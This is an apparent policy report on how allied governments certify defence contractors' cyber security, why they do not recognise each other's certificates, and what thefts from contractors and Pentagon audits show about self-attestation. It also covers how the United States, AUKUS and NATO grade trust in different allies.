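On 12 March 2025, Canada announced the Canadian Program for Cyber Security Certification (CPCSC), which closely resembles CMMC. Crowell & Moring's *Canadian CMMC?* (2025) describes a programme with three levels, a mix of self-assessment, outside assessment and government assessment, and a four-phase rollout.

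Britain's Ministry of Defence launched its Defence Cyber Certification in 2025. It has four levels, numbered 0 to 3, and private certification bodies assess companies against a British defence standard.

Australia's Defence Industry Security Program is older and broader. The Department of Defence admits companies as members at a level that matches how secret their work is, and it considers their staff, buildings and management as well as their computers. Its core cyber requirement is the "Essential Eight", a set of Australian government protective measures, but the department has also accepted American and British standards as alternatives.

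| Scheme | Baseline standard | Assessor | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: CMMC | NIST SP 800-171, Revision 2 | The company itself, since the suspension | Condition of contracts that involve the information; false statements can lead to lawsuits |
| Canada: CPCSC, as announced in 2025 | ITSP.10.171, which mirrors Revision 3 | The company, an outside assessor or the government, depending on level | To become a condition of defence contracts in phases |
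| Britain: Defence Cyber Certification | Defence Standard 05-138 | Private certification bodies | Evidence that a company meets the cyber level set for a contract |
| Australia: Defence Industry Security Program | Essential Eight or an accepted alternative | Department of Defence, relying partly on the company's own reports | Membership, which companies need for classified defence work |

### Two versions of one standard

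Canada and the United States chose different versions of the same standard. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, concluded in March 2025 that mutual recognition did not appear feasible for the time being because the security controls in the two versions, Revisions 2 and 3, differ significantly. A Canadian firm that has passed one assessment therefore hasn't shown that it would pass the other.

Allies that adopted the same version could still have different requirements. Revision 3 leaves blanks for governments or companies to fill in, such as the number of failed logins that locks an account. If Canada allowed five attempts and the United States three, a company that allowed five would meet Canada's requirement but not the American one.

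This is still probably the easiest obstacle to remove. *Big Changes Coming for Government Contractors*, by Leiter, Sullivan and Rechden, reports that on 23 June 2026 American officials proposed a rule that would apply Revision 3 to every federal contractor that handles controlled unclassified information. Until the Pentagon moves to Revision 3, a Canadian firm could meet the standard proposed for the rest of the American government but not the one in its missile contract.

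### Whom would an ally ask?

If Norway doubts an American facility clearance, it can ask the American security authority, which granted the clearance and must tell Norway about changes to it. Norway has no equivalent authority to ask about a CMMC certificate, because an assessor hired by the contractor issues it. Neither the assessor nor the contractor has to tell a foreign government if the contractor later rebuilds its network or lets its defences lapse. The assessor also depends on fees from the companies it assesses.

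By August 2026 more than 110 firms could do these assessments, and about 2,000 contractors had received certificates from them, according to The Cyber AB (2026). The Cyber AB enforces a code of conduct and can discipline assessors. But it answers to the Pentagon under a contract and cannot commit the United States to protect British information. Britain's private certification bodies could not make such a commitment for the British government either.

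The United States has so far brought foreign companies into its own scheme. People and companies from 30 countries take part, and foreign firms can apply to become assessors. A British assessor could then examine a British factory without an American having to travel there. The factory would still receive an American certificate for meeting American rules, so neither government would have to trust the other's judgement.

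### Promises that stop at classified information

General security agreements cover classified information, so the host government's duties to clear companies, inspect them and report losses do not automatically extend to controlled unclassified information. Governments can add rules for a particular project, as the F-35 partners did for their testing programme. In an ordinary subcontract, however, a British firm's duty to protect an unclassified American drawing comes from the contract, and the British government is not a party to it. British officials would need a new agreement, and possibly new legal powers, to inspect the firm's network for the Pentagon.

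The United States has no RESTRICTED level, which adds to the difficulty. Many allies mark their mildly sensitive military papers RESTRICTED, so these count as classified and the treaties cover them. The United States leaves similar papers unclassified and protects them through contracts.

Even where treaties cover this kind of material, as with NATO RESTRICTED, governments only lightly check the suppliers that hold it. Inspecting them all would be expensive, since the Pentagon alone relies on about 200,000 companies, many times the number of cleared American facilities.

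### Who answers for a false statement?

The US government can sue a contractor that lies about its security to obtain federal money. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover up to three times its losses, and whistleblowers can sue on its behalf. The Justice Department has used the law against contractors accused of ignoring cyber security rules, according to *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*, by the law firm Jenner & Block. The firm argues that the suspension may have increased companies' exposure to such suits, because their own statements are now the main form of verification. Ramish and Prince (2026) give a similar warning in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*.

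A British certificate does not fit easily into this system, because it records a British assessor's opinion that a firm meets a British standard. If the Pentagon accepted the certificate and the firm's security turned out to be poor, American lawyers would struggle to show that the firm had lied to the United States. The Pentagon could ask the firm for a separate signed statement that it meets the American requirements, but the firm would have to study those requirements and compare them with its own systems, which is much of the work that recognition was supposed to save.

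Clearances depend less on such lawsuits, because the host government investigates the company beforehand. The American cyber scheme relies more on the company's fear of being sued, which is probably weaker in a firm whose staff, records and assets are all abroad.

### Data in someone else's cloud

Many small firms store their files with a cloud provider, so the provider's security matters as much as their own. The Pentagon expects a provider that stores controlled unclassified information to meet the "Moderate" level of FedRAMP, the US government's approval scheme for cloud services, or to show that its security is equivalent. The rule proposed in June would set FedRAMP Moderate as the minimum across the federal government.

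Even American companies find the rules on cloud suppliers confusing. According to The Cyber AB, a contractor must first work out whether its supplier counts as a cloud provider, and then whether the supplier's FedRAMP approval is valid. If the supplier has no approval, the contractor must examine a large body of evidence that the service meets an equivalent standard. The Cyber AB itself rents a special Microsoft service for government work and calls it extremely expensive.

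A British or Canadian firm may already use a cloud provider that its own government considers safe. The Pentagon has no reason to know that provider, and a court in the provider's country might be able to order the provider to hand over data. Allied governments have the same worry about American providers. Accepting another country's certificate may therefore also mean accepting its choice of cloud providers and the laws that apply to them, and the certificate contains little information about either.

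### Assessing a company together

In December 2025 the United States adopted a middle course between checking foreign companies on its own and relying on their governments. When assessors from the Pentagon's Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA) examine a company in a partner country, DCMA's *International Joint Assessment Business Rules* (2025) let the partner government send its own assessors to take part.

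These assessors must be government employees, or cleared contractors who work directly for the partner government, so a private certification firm cannot fill the role independently. They need the same training as American assessors, and the Pentagon runs background checks on them. Their own superiors sign the training forms and confirm each year who is qualified, so the Americans accept the partner government's word to that limited extent.

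A visit needs at least 90 days' notice. The team's American leader agrees the plan with the partner government and decides how many Americans should come, taking into account earlier work with that country and its knowledge of cyber security. The partner provides an interpreter, and its assessors write their notes in English. The team then checks whether the company meets the Pentagon's requirements. If the assessors disagree about a requirement, the American leader decides, subject to the agency's internal approval. Only the Americans may enter the result in the Pentagon's databases.

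The partner receives a copy of the full report, which contains far more than NATO's one-page form about a clearance. If the company appeals, officials from both governments handle the appeal together. DCMA could also send fewer people as it gains confidence in a partner, until British officials did most of the work at a British factory. But under the procedure, no British finding would become final without American approval.

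The suspension has reduced the need for these visits, because contracts can no longer require a Level 3 assessment. The procedure still has some use, because DCMA's rules also cover "DoD High" assessments, another kind of government review, and foreign firms that want to become assessors.

### What would recognition save?

A company that sells to several allied governments may have to pay for several assessments of the same network. GAO reports that the Pentagon estimated in 2021 that an American assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on its type. The Cyber AB argues that proving the same controls twice "adds cost and time without adding security", and suggests that assessors give credit for accredited certificates a company already holds. Allied certificates could qualify for this credit if their schemes were accredited.

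Recognition could also keep suppliers in the market. Davies has warned that small businesses are turning down Pentagon contracts because of compliance costs. Foreign firms that get only a small part of their sales from American work presumably find it even easier to refuse. Allied assessors could also ease the shortage of assessors if Phase II restarts. CSIS counted only 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors in late 2025.

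These savings are limited because, as the comments to the task force suggest, companies spend a lot on meeting the requirements as well as on proving that they meet them. If the United States accepted Canadian certificates but kept its own list of controls, a Canadian firm would avoid a second assessment but would still need to install any required controls missing from the Canadian list. Governments would save companies more by agreeing on a single standard.

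The main argument against recognition is that assessors vary in rigour. One may ask to see a log and test whether it records a break-in, while another may accept a written policy of keeping logs. Self-assessments vary even more. The Cyber AB admits that its own self-assessment was less rigorous than the practice assessment it later paid for and the official one that followed. It blames a conflict of interest, since IT staff who report faults to their bosses may seem to be reporting their own failures. The Cyber AB has an interest in promoting outside assessment, but its admission is more credible because it is unflattering.

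This argument has become awkward for the United States because, while Phase II is suspended, the Pentagon accepts a British firm's own word that it meets the American requirements but would not accept an independent British assessor's certificate instead. That position makes sense if the Pentagon cares most about its own list of controls and its ability to sue, but it is harder to defend if the aim is the most reliable check. Britain would have little reason to accept an American company's self-assessment, since the American scheme's own accreditation body calls that method a failure.

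### Why clearances travel further

A common standard is not enough for recognition. Canada and the United States are not close to recognising each other's certificates, even though their lists of requirements have the same origin. Britain and the United States recognise each other's facility clearances despite having different vetting rules, inspectors and standards for safes. They can do this because each has promised to protect the other's secrets and has named an authority that is accountable when something goes wrong.

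Having a government authority run a security scheme is not enough to make an ally accept it. Australia's Department of Defence runs its own industry programme and has long accepted the American standard as one way to meet its cyber requirement, yet the Pentagon has not accepted membership of the Australian programme in place of CMMC. Australia lacks an agreement that applies its government's promises to the kind of information CMMC protects.

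Countries can accept each other's certificates even when the assessors are private, if a government backs the assessors' work. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, more than 30 countries accept certificates for security products such as firewalls and smart cards. Commercial laboratories usually do the testing, but a national certification body supervises them and issues the certificate, and experts from other member countries periodically examine that body's work. The arrangement mostly covers the less demanding levels of testing, and members can still make their own checks on products that protect their most sensitive systems.

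An allied agreement on company certificates could follow the same pattern. The British Ministry of Defence would supervise the private assessors, confirm their certificates to the Pentagon and report any company that later fell short. The ministry would have to accept some blame for mistakes at thousands of small firms it has never visited, which may be why governments have preferred to leave the matter to contracts. Governments that wanted to rely on a common security checklist for AI developers would also have to choose between accepting that responsibility and relying on contracts, but they would have far fewer companies to supervise.

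## What do thefts from defence contractors show about certified security?

Hackers and insiders have stolen military secrets from contractors in countries that clear companies, vet employees and set rules for computer networks. Most of the publicly known thefts happened on unclassified networks, where governments largely trusted companies to follow the rules. Those thefts are therefore better evidence about whether companies follow rules when nobody checks than about whether facility clearances work. Fewer cases involved trusted insiders or classified files, but those should worry a government that relies on an ally's clearance.

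### Fifty employees and one IT worker

In July 2016 hackers broke into an Australian aerospace engineering firm with 50 employees, a subcontractor on defence projects. They took about 30 gigabytes of data on the F-35, the P-8 patrol aircraft, a guided bomb kit and several naval vessels. SecurityWeek reported that some of the data fell under ITAR, the American export rules for military technology. The United States therefore lost information from a network it did not supervise.

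The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the intelligence agency then responsible for national cyber security, learned of the break-in only in November, after the hackers had had access for about four months. Shaikh reports in *Secret Data on Australian Fighter Jets and Navy Ships Stolen* that an unnamed "partner organization" alerted the ASD.

Mitchell Clarke, an ASD official, told a conference in October 2017 that the compromise was "extensive and extreme" and blamed "sloppy admin" at a firm with only one IT person, according to SBS's *Top secret information about fighter jets, navy ships stolen*. One stolen diagram of a new navy ship was so detailed that a viewer could zoom in on the captain's chair and see that it was a metre from the navigator's.

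Infosecurity Magazine reported that the stolen data was unclassified and that the government stressed national security was not at risk. The minister Christopher Pyne said the thief could have been a state, a non-state group or someone working for another company. The diagram would still have been useful to a foreign navy, even if the government was right that no stolen file met the test for classification.

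### Secret plans on an unclassified network

The US Navy had a more serious loss in January and February 2018. Chinese government hackers broke into the computers of a contractor for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Rhode Island, according to American officials in The Washington Post's *China hacks Navy contractor, secures data on sub warfare*. The hackers took 614 gigabytes of data on the Sea Dragon project, including plans for a supersonic anti-ship missile that American submarines were due to carry by 2020. The project was closely held, but the contractor kept the files on its unclassified network, according to Defense News' *Chinese hackers steal sensitive Navy program data* (2018).

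This was possible because officials usually classify information item by item. The stolen items were technically unclassified on their own but might have counted as classified in combination, according to HotHardware's *Chinese Hack US Navy Contractor And Steal Secret Weapons Program Data*. For example, one file might give a missile's dimensions, another its fuel, and a third the details of a test. An analyst with all three could estimate the missile's range, even if no single file included it. A security aspects letter has the same weakness, because it lists only the elements that are classified on their own.

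The Navy and the FBI investigated, but officials did not name the contractor, so an ally with its own sensitive work at the same company could have learned of the breach only from the US government or the company. On 8 June 2018, the day the theft became public, the Secretary of Defense asked the Pentagon's inspector general to assess how well contractors protected this kind of information.

Recent attacks on the US government's own networks fit the same pattern. In November 2026 hackers got into the Air Force's cloud computing system but did not affect any classified or mission-critical systems, according to the Associated Press' *Hackers Got Into the Air Force Cloud Computing System* (2026). *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites an anonymous source who said something similar about another breach that month. Classified networks are probably harder to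 enter from outside, since governments generally keep them apart from the internet. But governments are less likely to disclose thefts of classified files, so the public cases may exaggerate the difference.

### When the thief runs the company

Peter Williams, an Australian, worked for ASD from about 2007 to the mid-2010s, according to Lawfare. He later became general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris that develops tools for breaking into phones and computers. Over three years from 2022, he stole eight components of these tools, which the company was supposed to sell only to the US government and selected allies.

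Williams sold the stolen material to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. The contracts promised up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, with extra payments for technical support. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, the thefts cost the company $35 million. Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025. On 24 February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, noting that he had acknowledged harming the intelligence communities of both the United States and Australia. CyberScoop reported that the US Treasury sanctioned the broker.

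While the thefts were going on, Williams blamed one of Trenchant's developers for a leak and fired him, according to SecurityWeek. Under NATO's rules, the company's facility security officer makes the first inquiry into a breach, and that officer may report to a manager in Williams's position. Herman Simm posed a similar problem in Estonia, where he spied while running the authority responsible for catching spies.

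Prosecutors charged Williams with stealing trade secrets, not classified information, so the case does not prove that a clearance failed. But Williams had worked for an allied intelligence agency and held the most senior job in the unit, and few employees could have had a more reassuring record. The case is also the closest of these to a theft of model weights, because Williams's buyer received components of working software, whereas the buyer of a stolen drawing still has to build the missile.

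Classified information can also escape through carelessness. In 2016 a contractor for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body that deals with weapons of mass destruction, reported that classified material had spilled into unclassified systems. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) found that some of it stayed on a commercial cloud service and a webmail server for almost two years because neither the agency nor the contractor dealt with it promptly. The auditors described an exposure, not a known theft. They asked the agency to review the performance of the contracting officer responsible, and its director found no reason for disciplinary action.

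Hackers can also remain undetected for years. Muncaster (2013), in *‘Chinese’ attack sucks secrets from US defence contractor*, reported that QinetiQ, a British-owned contractor, had lost classified data over three years to a group known as Comment Crew. (Journalists sometimes use "classified" loosely, as in the Australian case.) At a cleared American site reviewed on schedule, a three-year theft would span at least two reviews.

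### What auditors found when they checked

The audit that the Secretary of Defense requested in June 2018 tested contractors against the Pentagon's cyber security rules for controlled unclassified information. The auditors picked 26 companies from the 12,075 with Pentagon contracts worth at least $1 million. Only nine turned out to have relevant information on their own networks, and the auditors found faults at all nine. They added a tenth company from an earlier audit. Of the ten:

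- seven did not enforce multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login
- six did not fix known weaknesses in good time
- six did not protect sensitive data on removable media such as USB drives
- three did not produce activity reports or check their systems for unusual activity

A system administrator at one of the companies told the auditors that multifactor authentication was a financial hardship for small businesses and not standard among them. Officials at another thought it unnecessary because their building was well guarded, though guarding a building does little to stop remote attacks.

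The sample was small and not random, so it cannot show what share of all contractors had these faults. A more lenient auditor would also have counted fewer failures, and the Pentagon disagreed with the auditors about how strict its rules should be. The auditors wanted passwords of at least 15 characters and accounts that lock after 15 minutes of inactivity, but the chief information officer's staff replied that federal regulations did not allow the Pentagon to demand this.

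The most damaging finding was that the Pentagon's own contracting offices did not check that companies met the rules before awarding contracts, and did not always know which contracts involved sensitive information. The Pentagon therefore could not tell how much of this information its contractors held or whether they were protecting it, and could not honestly have assured an ally that they were.

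Later audits found similar weaknesses. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) reviewed five audits issued between 2018 and 2023, which covered 29 contractors, three of them in more than one audit. Contractors had failed to find or fix weaknesses promptly in four of the five audits and in all five fraud investigations that the office had supported. One of the audits, from 2020, concerned the Pentagon's artificial intelligence data and technology. It looked at only two contractors but made 14 recommendations about weak cyber security. Across the five audits, 24 recommendations were still open in October 2023, some after four years.

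### Companies' scores and the government's

Contractors report their compliance to the Pentagon as a score. A company that meets all 110 requirements scores 110, and the worst possible score is −203, because the most important requirements count for several points each. In 2022 government assessors compared 16 companies' own scores, which averaged about +56, with the results of a government review, which averaged about −58. These figures come from Etactics' *CyberAB September Town Hall*, a software vendor's account of a presentation by the assessor Nick DelRosso.

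The large gap of 114 points doesn't prove that the companies lied. In these reviews, assessors read the security plan in which a company explains how it meets each requirement, so a company with good security but a poor plan would have scored badly. DelRosso's office suspected that many companies did not understand the rules. Sixteen companies are also too few to represent the industry.

Companies' behaviour is stronger evidence that the scores were inflated. After the Pentagon announced in March 2022 that it would carry out such reviews, more than 150 scores fell by over 100 points, including one that went from perfect to the worst possible. The companies presumably lowered their scores because somebody might check them, not because their security had got worse.

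A low score can also be misleading. Companies most often failed the requirement to use encryption software that the government had tested and approved (Henderson and Spence, 2022, *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)*). But that approval often lapses when the software is updated, and DelRosso said his office would rather see a company install the update than keep the approval. Multifactor authentication was the second most often failed requirement, and assessors allowed less flexibility on it.

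Some false scores are deliberate. One contractor kept a positive score on file although its own records showed it had been assessed at −142, according to Forensic Legibility's *Federal Contract Eligibility Granted on a Security Score*. It corrected the score three months after the Justice Department subpoenaed it, and later paid $4.6 million to settle.

The Pentagon created CMMC to move away from such "self-attestation", according to the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024). But outside assessors need checking too. In 2025 the DoD Office of Inspector General reported on how the Pentagon authorised the firms that do the assessments. There was no formal quality check to confirm that each firm met every condition, according to Mondaq's *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting*. The inspector general noted that the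 Pentagon did not agree with, or did not fully address, five of the recommendations.

### Twenty sites with the same secret

Each government vouches for one site at a time, but the owner of a secret needs to know whether it will leak from any of the sites that hold it. Suppose 20 factories have the same drawing, and each has a 3 per cent chance per year of an undetected theft. (The figure is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true rate.) If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46 per cent. Over five years it rises to about 95 per cent.

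Each of the 20 governments could therefore truthfully report that its factory would probably keep the drawing safe, even though the drawing would probably be stolen from at least one factory within two years. Sharing it with five factories instead of 20 would cut the yearly chance of a theft from 46 to 14 per cent.

The table shows how the result for 20 factories changes under other assumptions.

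| Yearly chance of theft at each of 20 sites | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| 3% at every site, independent | 46% |
| 1% at every site, independent | 18% |
| 1% at 19 sites and 30% at one, independent | 42% |
| 21% at every site in one year out of ten, 1% in other years | 26% |
| 3%, but either every site loses the drawing or none does | 3% |

The third row resembles a programme with one subcontractor like the Australian firm. If twenty factories hold the same drawing and one leaves it exposed, excellent security at the other nineteen does little to protect it, so an ally should care more about the weakest site than about the average.

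In the last two rows, the sites share a weakness, such as a flaw in software they all use. The average risk at each site is still 3 per cent a year, but thefts tend to happen in the same year. This makes a year with no theft more likely, but it also makes bad years much worse. In a bad year in the fourth row, the owner should expect about four of the 20 factories to lose the drawing.

If every site holds the same drawing, the owner is better off with correlated risks than with independent ones of the same average, because the first theft does nearly all the damage. If each site holds a different secret, correlation doesn't change the average number lost, but it can expose many at once, which is harder to recover from and could compromise several parts of the same weapon.

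In practice, a shared weakness probably raises the average risk too, because it adds to the risks each site already had. If every factory keeps its ordinary 3 per cent risk but faces 21 per cent in one year out of ten, the chance of at least one theft in an average year is about 51 per cent rather than 46 per cent.

In the audits, the inspector general kept finding the same few faults at different companies, which suggests that shared weaknesses are common. Attackers also reuse their methods. In August 2026 the FBI disabled tools that one China-linked group had used to target NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Senate and several other federal bodies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *FBI disables China-linked hacking tools used against US agencies*). American officials believe that hackers used a single AI-powered tool in recent intrusions at the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture (Bosch, 2026,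 *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies*). Contractors face AI hacking tools as well. In November Google described one used in an intrusion in the American aerospace sector (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*).

Common standards could make the correlation worse. If 20 governments inspect their factories with the same checklist, they will all miss whatever it leaves out. This is a drawback of the uniform rules that make recognition easier, although it is probably smaller than the benefit of bringing the weakest sites up to a decent level.

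### In defence of signed statements

Attestations still have value because they set a minimum standard, even if some companies fall short of it. To sign one honestly, a company must at least read the requirements and compare them with its own network. Many firms would otherwise never do so, particularly those with one IT worker.

It also creates liability under the False Claims Act. A company that lied can owe triple damages plus up to $27,018 for each false claim, according to the inspector general's 2023 report. Contractors seem to take this seriously. In a survey by the security vendor Kiteworks, 84 per cent of respondents worried about liability for an inaccurate score, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Kiteworks Report Finds CMMC Readiness Gap Among Defense Contractors*.

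Companies have also become less sure of their own scores. In a 2026 survey of 302 contractors by CyberSheath, a firm that sells compliance services, 65 per cent were highly confident that their score was accurate, down from 94 per cent in 2024, MeriTalk reported. The average score had risen from +33 to +51 in a year. Only 1 per cent said they were fully ready for an assessment, according to Cybersecurity Dive, though the higher scores and lower confidence could mean that companies have improved their security and begun to judge it more strictly.

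The same contract rules require companies to report incidents. Between March 2015 and June 2018, 126 contractors reported 248 incidents to the Pentagon, including intrusions, stolen laptops and accidental disclosures. These reports let the government warn other companies and work out what it has lost. Allies also benefit if the government passes the warnings on.

The number of reports is hard to interpret, however. It is small compared with the 12,075 companies that have large Pentagon contracts, but many of those companies hold nothing sensitive. Perhaps few of the others had incidents, or perhaps they didn't notice them. In a very small sample, the audit found several companies that never looked at their activity logs, and such companies would have little to report.

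Successes are even harder to count. When a second login step stops a hacker, the company may never know, and newspapers don't report it. Lists of famous thefts therefore make security rules look less effective than they are. A fair test would compare similar companies with and without the rules, but the Pentagon applies its rules to all contractors that hold the same kind of information.

The main weakness of attestation is that the government can sue a company for a false statement, but not for losing a missile design after truthfully attesting that it met all 110 requirements. The falling scores of 2022 suggest that attestation works best when companies expect someone to check their claims. In a 2022 audit of research contractors, the DoD Office of Inspector General warned that faults could go undetected under existing contracts, because a new rule requiring checks applied only to new or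 extended contracts.

### What happens between allies after a theft?

The United States continued to trust Australia after the theft there. The first F-35s to be based permanently in Australia arrived in December 2018, about a year after the theft became public. The United States has since given Australian-owned companies easier access to its most sensitive secrets and exempted much defence trade with Australia from export licences. Australia has likewise continued to work with the United States on AUKUS after Williams sold an American contractor's tools to a Russian broker.

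Governments seldom announce that they are sharing less with an ally, so either country may have quietly withheld something. In the Australian case, the United States also had no formal recognition to withdraw, because it does not recognise Australian certificates for networks that hold unclassified files. It could have refused export licences for the firm or asked the prime contractor to drop the firm without questioning Australian clearances.

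When one company has been careless, it makes sense to punish the firm rather than the country. As in the Simm case, cutting off the whole country would encourage other governments to hide their losses. But this leniency means that a government faces few consequences for supervising its small contractors badly, unless its allies can tell whether a firm was unlucky or the national system rarely checks contractors.

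## How does trust differ from one ally to another?

The United States shares most of its intercepted communications with Britain but not with Turkey, although both belong to NATO. The table lists five grades of trust, from closest to most distant.

| Grade | States | What they may share | Instrument | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes | Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand, United States | Most signals intelligence and much other intelligence | Intelligence agreements dating from 1946 | Common handling rules and compartments |
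| AUKUS | Australia, Britain, United States | Nuclear submarine technology, and many arms exports without a licence | Agreements on submarines and an exemption in American export rules | Comparable export laws and a list of approved users |
| NATO members | 32 states | NATO classified information, for those who need it | The 1997 agreement and NATO's security policy | Inspections by the NATO Office of Security |
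| NATO partners with security agreements | Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine, among others | NATO information needed for a shared activity | An agreement with NATO | A survey by the Office and the originator's consent |
| States with only a bilateral agreement | India, for example | Whatever the other government decides to release | A general security agreement, sometimes with an industrial security annex | Visits by security officials and case-by-case decisions |

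The grades of trust overlap, and a country's position depends on what it wants access to. New Zealand receives Five Eyes intelligence but can't use the AUKUS export exemption. Japan is outside NATO but has an F-35 assembly line, which most NATO members lack.

The Five Eyes countries share secrets by default, while under most other agreements an official needs a reason to share one. Under the British-American agreement of 1946, which the two governments declassified in 2010, each side shares its work on foreign communications unless it asks to exclude something and the other agrees. Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined over the next decade.

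### How the United States decides

American policy on military secrets starts from the opposite assumption. No foreign government is entitled to them, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *United States National Disclosure Policy* (2001), a fact sheet that an American official presented at a conference in Canberra. The policy itself is classified. Under it, an official may release classified military information only if all five of these conditions hold:

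- The release is consistent with American foreign policy towards the recipient.
- It does not put American military security at unreasonable risk, for example by giving away a technological lead.
- The recipient will protect the information substantially as the United States does.
- The United States gains at least as much as the information is worth.
- The release includes only what its purpose requires.

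Only the third condition, which the American survey teams help to check, concerns the recipient's security. The other four concern American interests.

The policy also divides military information into eight categories and sets a maximum level for each country in each category. The fact sheet illustrates this with imaginary countries. Country A may receive TOP SECRET military intelligence and SECRET information about equipment already in service, but only CONFIDENTIAL information about how to design or manufacture it. Country B may receive SECRET intelligence but nothing about design or manufacture. A government can therefore trust an ally to operate a missile, or trust it with intelligence about an enemy's missiles, without trusting it with information about how to build one.

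In 2001 American officials were making about 12,000 disclosure decisions a year, too many for the National Disclosure Policy Committee to consider individually. Foreign disclosure officers in the armed forces make most of them, within the limits for each country. The Marine Corps Association's *Foreign Disclosure* advises marines to involve their disclosure officer as soon as anyone mentions foreign nationals. A release above a country's limit needs an exception, which the committee must approve unanimously. If members disagree, the chair proposes a decision, which they can appeal to the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense.

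Disclosure rules vary with circumstances. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992), officials withheld details of a weapon's vulnerability to countermeasures until the buyer had completed the purchase. But during actual or imminent hostilities, a senior American commander could give even TOP SECRET information to an allied force taking part in combined operations and report the disclosure afterwards.

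Some technologies need further approval. A request for a stealth fighter with night vision and satellite navigation might go through a separate review for each of those three technologies, and any reviewing body can block the sale, according to GAO's *Technology Release and Foreign Disclosure* (2026). Officials then often look for a substitute, such as a different radio, that would let the rest of the sale proceed.

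Markings on individual documents record these decisions. NOFORN bars release to all foreigners, while "REL TO", short for "releasable to", allows release to the governments listed after it. FVEY covers all the Five Eyes. An intelligence report marked "REL TO USA, AUS, GBR" may go to Australia and Britain, but a disclosure officer who wants to show it to a Canadian must normally ask the originator first. The person who writes a report usually proposes its marking, and probably has more to fear from a leak than from an ally's complaint about being left out.

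### Arms exports without a licence

Even after a government decides to share, an American company often also needs permission under the arms export rules (ITAR) to send a weapon part or an unclassified drawing abroad. Since 1 September 2024, an exemption has let companies in the three AUKUS countries make many of these transfers without a licence.

Congress made the exemption conditional on the President certifying that Australia and Britain each had export controls comparable to the American ones. *When will AUKUS allies receive US export control exemptions?* (Harris, 2024) reports that the State Department told Congress about its progress in April 2024 but did not certify either country. It certified both in August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* (2026).

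The current text of eCFR's *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation* limits the exemption to transfers to or within the territory of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. American companies must be registered with the State Department, and Australian and British ones must be on a list of authorised users. The item must not be on a list of excluded technologies. Classified items qualify too, but companies must still follow their own country's industrial security rules. The exemption therefore removes the need for an export licence but not for a facility security clearance.

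To join the list, an Australian or British company signs terms and conditions, and the governments vet the company. Companies also promise at this stage not to misuse or pass on what they receive, according to the Federal Register (2024), so they need not repeat the promise for each shipment. The exemption applies only if every party to a deal is on the list. A British company that wants to send an American item on to a fourth country still needs American authorisation.

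More than 700 Australian and British organisations had joined by December 2025, when the U.S. Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025) made the exemption final. The department checked three months of licence requests for the two countries and found that its excluded technologies list would have ruled out about 18 per cent from the exemption. It processed those requests in an average of 16.6 days. The list includes technical data on submarines, even though submarines are AUKUS's main project. One commenter objected that this would disrupt AUKUS work, but the department replied that it still needed to review such transfers to protect critical technology.

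The exemption also affects less trade than its list of users suggests. According to the Congressional Research Service, a State Department official testified in 2023 that the "vast majority" of American arms trade with Australia went through sales between the two governments. The department said in January 2026 that it was not changing the process for such sales to Australia or Britain.

Companies have been slow to give up licences even where exemptions allow it. In February 2026 senior American and Australian officials exchanged letters urging industry to use the exemptions "rather than defaulting to licence applications", according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising the AUKUS licence-free environment to support projects under AUKUS [and GWEO]* (2026). A licence gives a cautious company official approval for a particular deal. Under an exemption, the company must decide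 for itself whether the deal qualifies, and it may be punished if it is wrong.

Canada is by most measures closer to the United States than Australia is, and its arms industry has had its own exemption for decades, but the AUKUS exemption doesn't cover Canada. When commenters asked for the same terms for Canada, the State Department answered that Congress had provided only for Australia and Britain.

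### What NATO asks of outsiders

Enclosure H of NATO's security policy, C-M(2002)49-REV1, covers countries outside the alliance. A non-member normally signs a security agreement with NATO before it receives classified information. It promises to protect the information to NATO's minimum standards, to use it only for the agreed cooperation and not to pass it to anyone else without the originator's consent. It must also name an authority responsible for these promises and clear its people before they see anything at CONFIDENTIAL or above.

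A good survey by the NATO Office of Security does not entitle a non-member country to any particular document. Each release must serve an activity that the alliance has approved, and the document's originator must agree to the release. The same rules apply to classified contracts. An earlier version of NATO's industrial policy (NATO, 2015) treated a contract with a company in a non-member country as a release of information, which always needed the originator's consent.

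These duties resemble a member's, but a partner, unlike a member, cannot block the standards it must meet or veto other decisions of the organisation whose inspectors it admits. Sweden was in this position for decades before it joined NATO in 2024.

### Turkey and India

Turkey became a partner in the F-35 programme in 2002. It planned to buy 100 aircraft, and its companies made more than 900 parts, including centre fuselages and landing gear. On 12 July 2019 it received the first components of the S-400, a Russian air defence system. Five days later the White House announced that Turkey could no longer take part in the programme.

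American officials feared that operating the two systems together would reveal how the Russian radar could detect the aircraft, and that the knowledge would reach Moscow. They were not objecting that Turkish factories had failed to protect drawings. The Pentagon went on accepting Turkish parts into 2022, because it needed time to find other suppliers and expected the switch to cost at least $500 million. Turkey lost its place in a programme in which it had been among the closest partners, but it remained a NATO member with the same duties and rights under the 1997 agreement.

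India has moved in the other direction, one agreement at a time:

| Year | Step | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | General security agreement | Exchange of classified military information between the governments |
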